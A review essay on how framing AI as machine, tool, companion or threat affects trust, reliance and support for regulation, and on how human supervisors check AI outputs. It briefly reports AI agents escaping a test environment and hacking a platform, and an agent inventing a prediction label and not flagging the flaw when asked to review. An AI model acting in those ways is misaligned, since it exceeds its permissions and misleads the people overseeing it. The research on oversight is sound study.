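*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used videos instead of short pitches and measured what people did as well as what they said. Each video lasted less than five minutes. One presented large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for. The third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. A fourth group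 watched no video.

In the first study, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion group, to whom AI had been presented as more like a person, gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. But they rated their trust in the models' outputs at 4.31 out of 7, lower than the tool group's 4.77.

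The second study, with 604 people, measured reliance. For each of eight difficult factual questions, participants read a response from a fictional AI system called Theta and then chose between two answers. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned all diving there.

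| Video | How often people gave Theta's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance, but the machine group was more sensitive to contradictions. Its members agreed with 87% of consistent responses and 57% of contradictory ones, a gap of 30 percentage points, compared with 23 points across all participants.

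This fits the critics' view that a plain account of how AI works encourages scrutiny. It does not show that scrutiny made people more accurate, because Theta's contradictory responses were right as often as its consistent ones. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error. In the first study, people who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing, which counts against the idea that AI loses its appeal once people learn how it works.

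The companion video may have failed to increase reliance because it made AI seem more sociable rather than more able. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, people's willingness to take a system's advice seems to depend more on how competent they think it is than on whether they think it has feelings. Describing AI as godlike implies that it is supremely competent, so it might increase reliance where a friendly description does not, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

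Short definitions can also change how people picture AI. In tests reported in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to focus on the idea that it is sentient or conscious.

### News of AI advances

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested whether reading about new AI capabilities makes people trust the technology. In spring 2024, 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel each read three short texts based on articles from news and science websites. Half read about advances in AI, and half read about other scientific advances in the same fields. They then rated how much they trusted each advance.

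| Field | AI advance | Other advance | Trust in the AI advance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 lower |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 lower |
| Dating | Companion chatbots such as Replika | The role of brain chemicals in romantic love | 1.22 lower |

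News of AI's abilities clearly did not win people over here, but the comparisons are uneven. Trusting a finding about babies means believing it, while trusting a companion chatbot might mean letting it into your life. The medical texts are the fairest comparison because both describe something a doctor might use on a patient, and they produced by far the smallest gap.

Participants also rated their fear and excitement, how well they understood each advance, and whether it could benefit humanity. In a statistical model, these four ratings accounted for about 90% of the gap in trust in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in language. Fear mattered most for language, and excitement mattered most for medicine. The results suggest that people trusted AI less partly because it frightened them more and excited them less than other science did.

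Fear is part of threat-based awe, and excitement often goes with the pleasant kind, but neither emotion is awe itself. If awe affects trust in the same way, admiring and threatening descriptions should have opposite effects on it. That would count against critics' claim that both lull people into accepting AI. However, the model cannot establish that these emotions affect trust, because existing distrust of AI may have led people to report more fear.

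Mystery did not make people more trusting either. In medicine, how well people said they understood an advance hardly affected their trust. In language and dating, the figures imply that people felt they understood the AI advances less well than the others and trusted them less as a result. Under enchanted determinism, one would instead expect people to be impressed by what they could not explain.

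*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing whether people see AI as magical. In its fifth study, 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or other sciences. The AI advances included ChatGPT, and the others included the finding that a brain area involved in speech also helps produce sign language.

Participants found the two kinds of advance about equally impressive but associated AI much less with the laws of nature, by an average of 1.56 points. Jackson and colleagues think people see AI, like God, as operating outside those laws. But people may simply connect a discovery about the brain with biology and a chatbot with computer code, without thinking that the chatbot breaks any laws. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that being associated with natural laws is different from being bound by them.

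People who read about AI also reported less religious conviction, by 0.71 points on average and 1.05 among those who identified as religious. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people need God's help less when technology seems able to solve their problems. But weaker religious conviction does not imply more trust in AI, and the researchers did not measure trust in AI or support for controlling it.

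A smaller study in the same paper suggests that some of the awe may be directed at people. After a day-long seminar on AI, 76 business executives were more likely to believe that automation gives humans "superhuman" abilities and lets them break the laws of nature. An executive who thinks AI has made her superhuman probably feels less small. She may not defer to the system at all, and could be careless with it because she feels in charge.

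### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

The critics' claim that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms is easier to test than the rest of their argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States. Participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated different risks, including present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

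The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This supports the one step that both arguments share, which is that threatening descriptions raise people's estimate of AI's power. The change was modest, and people still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

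The catastrophe headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, those who read the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing present harms.

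*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on these results, concludes that one worry about AI generally adds to another. That seems right for individuals, who can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software. But the critics are also concerned about institutions. A parliamentary committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on extinction are not available for hiring software. An experiment with headlines cannot measure that kind of distraction.

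In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about AI governance, how powerful AI is and their feelings toward it. These topics are closer to awe, but the article concentrates on the ratings of risk.

### Whether threatening messages increase support for regulation

People may accept that AI could be catastrophic and still not want anyone to restrain it. An online experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested this with a nationally representative sample. People who read about AI as a force for social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box, when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures of menacing AIs from films had no effect by themselves. The results show that admiring and threatening texts can lead to different policy opinions, but the comparison does not show which text changed people's opinions.

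More recent studies have used messages about superintelligence and extinction, but with weaker designs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions.

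Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Among the ten who called themselves experts, it fell by 4 points because two lowered their estimates. The share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

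People also became more confident in their estimates. Newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. According to the argument for deference, awe makes people doubt their own judgement. If the talk awed anyone, it does not seem to have had that effect. But Kestin and Soares did not measure awe, and a person can become more sure that AI is dangerous while becoming less sure that she can spot its mistakes.

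The event had no comparison group, and most of the audience were worried before they arrived. After an hour on the dangers of AI, some may have felt obliged to report a higher number, especially because the speaker was one of the researchers. In a pilot study by Noah C. Wilson, 80% of participants said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. This study has a similar weakness, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

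Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, by showing 1,063 Americans sets of four and asking which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work mainly for campaign and policy organisations, suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. Feeling powerless could be another reason. Someone who believes a superintelligence is about to overwhelm humanity may not see what signing a petition would achieve, but a parent can picture a rule that keeps a chatbot away from her son.

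Extinction messages may still increase support for regulation, because even the lowest-ranked message can persuade more people than no message would. The study also predates the AI incidents of 2026, which may have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held before and after one of those incidents became widely understood. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. In July 2026, conservative and liberal men and women heard that Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

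In August, new groups heard instead how OpenAI's agents had escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Few participants had known about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect and made future catastrophe seem plausible. This suggests that a specific account of what AI has done can be more persuasive than a sweeping statement about its power. The participants' horror fits Taylor and Uchida's finding that second-hand news rarely causes awe.

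Two further findings count against the arguments about power. In the first round, people supported six proposed safeguards, such as government testing and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried that AI would cause a catastrophe. People also disbelieved many of the "miraculous" claims about health, food and the economy in a pro-AI script. Critics who fear that admiring descriptions inflate belief in AI's power may be overestimating how many people believe such descriptions.

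These groups were small, Engagious reports no figures, and its aim was to find messages that work for supporters of safety rules. In a better test, researchers would give a large random sample the same facts about an AI system, worded in plain, admiring or threatening language for different groups, and measure how much awe each group felt. Participants would say whether they supported a specific law and decide whether to accept the system's answers, some of them wrong. The results could show whether the same description makes people more likely both to support the law and to defer to the system.

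### What opinion polls can show

People keep using AI more, but American polls from late 2026 show that the public is worried about it and wants it under control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

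People who are optimistic about AI often want oversight too. Among Americans who thought AI would have a very positive effect on the country, 43% still said the government had done too little to regulate it, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. This finding is about optimism, however, which is not the same as awe.

The public has heard dramatic descriptions of AI for years, so these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that such descriptions leave people passive. But the figures don't measure whether users check what a chatbot tells them, and they cannot show that awe, or any description of AI, caused the demand for control.

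The polls did not measure awe, and people can give the same answer for different reasons. A physicist astonished by AI's latest proof and a receptionist who has lost half her calls to a voice assistant may both say AI is developing too fast. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and 49% of all respondents opposed new data centres in their area. Someone can oppose a data centre because of its noise without feeling awe toward AI.

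Respondents may not have the same technology in mind. secondraven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* examined why two 2025 polls disagreed. Ipsos found Americans about evenly split on whether products and services that use AI do more good than harm, while Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited. secondraven repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and concluded that people were judging different things. Someone thinking of a phone's camera is unlikely to feel as much awe as someone thinking of superintelligence.

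People's views of AI risk also depend on who would be harmed. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% thought it was that risky for the average American. Awe at a distant, world-changing AI could lead more people to see AI as a serious risk to society without making them more careful with the chatbots they use.

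Small changes in a question can also produce large changes in support for control. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters about banning a local data centre. The ban had 57% support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards, even though voters were no less impressed by AI.

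*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already asks separately how risky people find AI, how unpredictable they think its consequences are and whether it needs regulation, and pollsters could add a question about awe. But if people who felt more awe also wanted more regulation, a third factor, such as following the news closely, might explain both. Comparing polls over time would not solve this problem either. In 2026, AI became more capable, serious incidents increased and the way people described AI changed, so a rise in support for oversight could be a response to any of these changes.

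## How awe could affect the people who supervise AI

Some people check AI systems for a living. A pharmacist who approves doses that an AI system suggests, for instance, sees hundreds of its outputs a week and learns roughly how often they are wrong. If she stops checking carefully, the reason may be awe, or it may be that she has checked two thousand doses and found no errors.

None of the workplace studies described below measured awe. They examined expertise, trust and how people treat a system they think is superior, any of which can lead a supervisor to accept wrong outputs even if the supervisor feels no awe. The closest thing to a test of awe came in autumn 2026, when AI results astonished mathematicians, but they still checked them.

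### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely once it has proved reliable. Psychologists studied it in aviation long before modern chatbots existed. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. They missed more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did it well.

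Checking less can be sensible. A check is worth making when

*e* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Here *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check reveals the error, *H* is the harm the error would do, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a reviewer reads letters that an AI system drafts to customers. Each check costs £5 of her time and reveals 80% of errors, and an average error costs the company £200. If 10% of the letters contain errors, a check prevents £16 of harm on average. If only 1% do, it prevents £1.60, and she would do better to read a small sample. But a wrong drug dose might do £100,000 of harm, so a check like this would be worth its cost even if only one dose in 10,000 were wrong.

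Rare errors also make people worse at checking. If one dose in 1,000 is wrong and the pharmacist sees 40 a day, she meets an error about once every 25 working days. On the other days, a careful check and a careless one have the same result. Her attention moves to work that seems to need it, such as the queue at the counter, and she gets little practice at recognising mistakes. This lowers *d*, so each check is worth less.

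Awe could affect any part of this calculation. A pharmacist in awe of the system might check it less because she thinks its errors are rarer than they are, or because she assumes she could never spot one. She might check it more if threat-based awe makes the possible harm seem greater, or if curiosity makes checking less tedious.

Researchers could compare supervisors who give the same estimates of the AI's error rate, their own chance of finding an error and the harm an error would do. If those in more awe still checked less, awe would have an effect beyond changing those estimates. If awe works only by distorting the estimates, an employer could largely undo its effect by telling supervisors the true figures.

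Supervisors also think about blame. In an experiment that Irlenbusch describes, people were more lenient towards someone whose delegated task went badly if it had been delegated to a machine rather than a human. A supervisor might therefore approve a doubtful output because "the system recommended it" is a good excuse. But in another of the studies, experienced workers resisted an algorithm's advice more because they felt accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. An observer could easily mistake the supervisor's approval for awe and the workers' resistance for a lack of it.

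### The robot evacuation experiment

A 2016 experiment suggests that people will follow a machine that has done nothing impressive. Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, which it did badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in, including those it had guided badly minutes earlier. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not go back to the door they knew.

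Awe is an unlikely explanation, because a robot that has just got lost does not seem vast. People in a smoky corridor have little time to think, and they may have assumed that whoever put an emergency robot there knew what it was for. They may also have trusted the researchers to keep them safe. Supervisors usually have more time and are more likely to know the system's record, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often they defer, but it does show that deference alone is not evidence of awe.

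### Visible reasoning

Many AI systems now show some of the reasoning behind their answers. The model writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final output, though users often see only a summary. This might help supervisors, because they can look for the step that went wrong.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that awe may instead encourage deference. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look as if it thinks, and so like something people could trust with a judgement. In their view, people defer to a thinker only when they also believe it knows better than they do, and that belief comes from reports of machines outperforming experts and the old idea that computers are objective.

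This is a theory, and the paper contains no new experiment. Lack and colleagues say outright that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. The data they cite come from other researchers, mostly in medicine, and concern explanations of several kinds:

- Explanations often change how much weight clinicians give to an AI system's advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.
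- In one study, some participants saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".
- Fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click a link to check the source.

The remark about the model is the closest of these to awe. The participants saw something that did not fit their understanding and decided their understanding was at fault, as the argument for deference predicts. But the paper does not report how many participants reacted this way, and respect for the system's competence could explain the reaction as well as awe could. The figure for Google is weak evidence about professionals, since someone looking up an actor's age has little reason to check the answer.

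Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models to explain themselves. That seems premature, because a supervisor can find a false statement in displayed reasoning even when, as they point out, the reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer. An experiment could show supervisors the same outputs with and without the reasoning and count how many wrong ones they accept. It could also test for something like the guru effect by checking whether people accept more wrong outputs when the reasoning is too hard to follow.

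Their paper also describes a mistake that awe might encourage, which they call the fallacy of composition. A system that is excellent at detecting pneumonia on chest scans may be poor at recognising rarer diseases, because skills that tend to go together in people may not do so in AI systems. But a doctor who has watched it find pneumonia that she missed may assume that it is good at reading scans in general, and this assumption is more tempting the more astonished she is.

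### Experts who missed the flaw

Expertise gives supervisors some protection against following wrong AI advice, but only if they use it. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which laypeople were more inclined to follow AI advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud, as instructed, while working with an AI agent. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left, a fact included in the instructions.

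Without human guidance, the agent dealt with the gap by inventing a label. For instance, it might mark people who work long hours as likely to leave, then use working hours to predict who had that mark. The resulting model's accuracy of 90% or more only measures how well it reproduces the agent's own rule, not how well it predicts who will actually leave.

Fifteen people submitted a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed. The flaw was in seven of the nine novices' models and four of the six experts' models (experts were people who rated their data science skills highly). Two people asked the agent to review its own work, but it did not alert either to the flaw.

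Before the session, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating such work to it. Those who trusted it more were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged and more satisfied, but their work was no better. A manager who judged the models by how confident participants sounded would therefore have learned mostly how much those participants trusted AI.

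How people worked mattered more than how they felt about AI. Those who kept more control understood their models better (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less of the task (−0.59). One designer produced everything the task required but, by the researchers' scoring, understood none of it. One expert handed the work to several agents at once and explained, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." He ran out of time before he could review the result.

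Distrust did not solve the problem either. The participant with the least trust, also a designer, disliked asking AI to do something she could not do herself, but felt she had no choice. She read the agent's responses closely, said she could not spot any problems, and ended up with a weak model in which she had little confidence. Awe mixed with fear might leave supervisors in the same position if it made them uneasy but no better at finding errors.

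People also misjudge how much control they keep. Before starting, participants said how involved they usually were when working with AI. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. This is a reason for caution about studies that ask people what they would do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) asked 121 laypeople to choose among three AI advisers for various imaginary tasks. They refused all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. People evidently want to be more careful with a system that can act, but the novices' behaviour suggests that they may not be when they face a deadline.

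Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Twenty people from one company are too few to establish the effects of expertise or trust, and the two were hard to separate because the experts also tended to trust AI more. The half-hour limit also forced people to choose between finishing the task and understanding it, while job applicants given the same task had several days. But many supervisors work under such limits, and people who had been told about the gap in the data still missed the flaw it caused.

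### How mathematicians responded in autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a mathematician said that a human who had done the same would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". One of the results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), another mathematician called its implications "staggering". Nobody measured awe, but both mathematicians spoke like people who had met something vast and had to change their picture of the world.

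They still asked questions. Human experts worked through the proof of the weaker hypothesis, and OpenAI withdrew three of the other manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, for example to patch proofs and correct statements, according to the Chinese finance portal 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

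On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. At dinner the night before, someone had asked the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away. Aaronson kept the word "apparently" in the title of the post he wrote that day, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

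The word was soon unnecessary. Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, and it ran to 17 million lines. Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They had confirmed four things:

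- The Lean version of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had vetted this wording before the proof existed.
- The code runs without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

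Individual mathematicians also ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that one independent program had checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used a second program to check the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the theorems depend, and published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

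### Why the checking survived

Checking the proof took much less work than finding it. No supervisor could read 17 million lines, but a computer can check them all equally reliably. By the equation for automation complacency, checking is then worthwhile even if an error is very unlikely, because *c* is small and *d* is close to 1.

Mathematicians also have a strong custom of checking proofs, whoever wrote them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked its author to look at 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The code was too big for the author's computer, and the author declined to comment on its correctness until Anthropic lent a machine that could run it. Similarly, after the October release, seven Lean experts warned against rushing to translate all of mathematics into Lean. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard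 and colleagues, 2026) says that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

Awe may also have helped. The Riemann proof attracted dozens of checkers within a day. But more than five weeks after OpenAI's release, nobody had systematically tested many of the manuscripts that came with Lean code, according to Xena. The most astonishing result received the most scrutiny, which fits the argument for caution. But it was also the most important result, and people would have wanted to know whether it was true even if they had felt no awe.

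The case is less reassuring about what the checkers relied on. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes successfully running all of OpenAI's Lean proofs without understanding any of them. Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to help with their checks, and it is made by the company whose AI had found the proof.

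This deference seems justified to me. Lean's checking program has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, but a false proof would now have to get past several programs that share little code. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one. The checking programs also give the same result whether a person or Claude Code starts them. People were relying on a system that had a good record in that area, and independent sources could contradict it.

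Mathematicians could check that the theorem was true without understanding why, which is the reverse of how most supervisors work. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages, and its main argument still rested on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove.

### What other supervisors lack

Most supervised work has no equivalent of Lean. A bank employee who reviews an AI system's loan refusals cannot run a program to find out which ones were mistakes. She also cannot wait to see whether the applicants repay, because they never get the loans. To check a refusal, she has to read the file and form a judgement, which may take nearly as long as making the decision from scratch. Her employer probably also counts how many files she closes, so she has less incentive to look for mistakes than a mathematician had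 with the Riemann proof, where finding a gap would have made him or her famous.

People can also misunderstand what a mechanical check has verified. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper announced a solution to a problem open since 1960, but its code covered only a lesser result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the full solution, but a reader who saw that the proof "checks in Lean" might have assumed so. The 90% accuracy in Ma and colleagues' study was correct but similarly misleading, because it measured how well the model predicted a label that the agent had made up.

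A supervisor with a good automatic test therefore still has to ask what the test establishes. Xena gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Lean counts zero among its natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean accepts it as properly formed, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. A person who knows both mathematics and Lean can spot the mistake at once, but may not check the statement if they are sure that the AI system never makes such mistakes.

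### Measures against over-reliance

Where nobody can automate the checking, employers have to change how people do it. Berger and colleagues recommend having a second person settle disagreements without seeing the AI's answer, which raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points but takes extra staff. Practical training made pupils more selective, whereas reading about ChatGPT's limitations mainly made students reject more of its correct suggestions. Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each piece of advice, but those who felt unsure often kept following a bad assistant. Employers can give this feedback only where somebody knows the answers.

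One of the best-known measures against over-reliance is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think first, including this one, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer who lets staff choose their software may lose the benefit. The measure can also cause under-reliance, because people who have committed to an answer tend to keep it. In the decisions Berger and colleagues analysed, they mostly did so even when the AI was right.

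Showing people how an AI system performs can make them rely on it more or less. Several experiments in Irlenbusch's survey found that feedback made people rely on an algorithm more, because they learned that it was better than they were. In one example, managers delegated more hiring decisions to an algorithm after seeing their own mistakes. Greater reliance is an improvement if the algorithm really is better. Irlenbusch recommends giving people evidence of how the algorithm performs on the particular task, compared with a realistic alternative such as a human's judgement. The survey reports few effect sizes.

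Knowing an AI system's accuracy on each type of task should help supervisors decide what to check. Suppose a system handles 600 insurance claims and gets 95% of them right. That figure alone gives its supervisor no reason to check one claim before another. If she has time for 100 and chooses them at random, she will come across about 5 of the 30 errors. If she learns that the system is right on 99% of the 500 routine claims but only 75% of the 100 unusual ones, she can check the unusual claims and come across 25 errors in the same amount of time. The information would also protect her against the fallacy of composition, in this case assuming that a system that amazed her with routine claims must be as good at the rest. However, somebody has to measure accuracy separately for each kind of claim, and do it again whenever the system changes.

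Another approach is to make errors less rare. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans so that security staff regularly have something to find. If an employer added one wrong dose a day to the pharmacist's 40, she would see 26 errors in 25 working days instead of one, for about 2.5% more work. The employer would have to remove every planted error before it reached a patient. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, or she would get good at finding planted errors instead of real ones.

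Adding a human does not always help, even when the system is carefully designed. Irlenbusch describes a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana in which an AI system screened applicants better alone than with human evaluators, who ignored its recommendations and returned to their own grading methods. In another study, people improved on an algorithm's loan decisions when they had plenty of information about the applicants and could question its advice. Supervisors need information to check the system against, which neither awe nor suspicion gives them.
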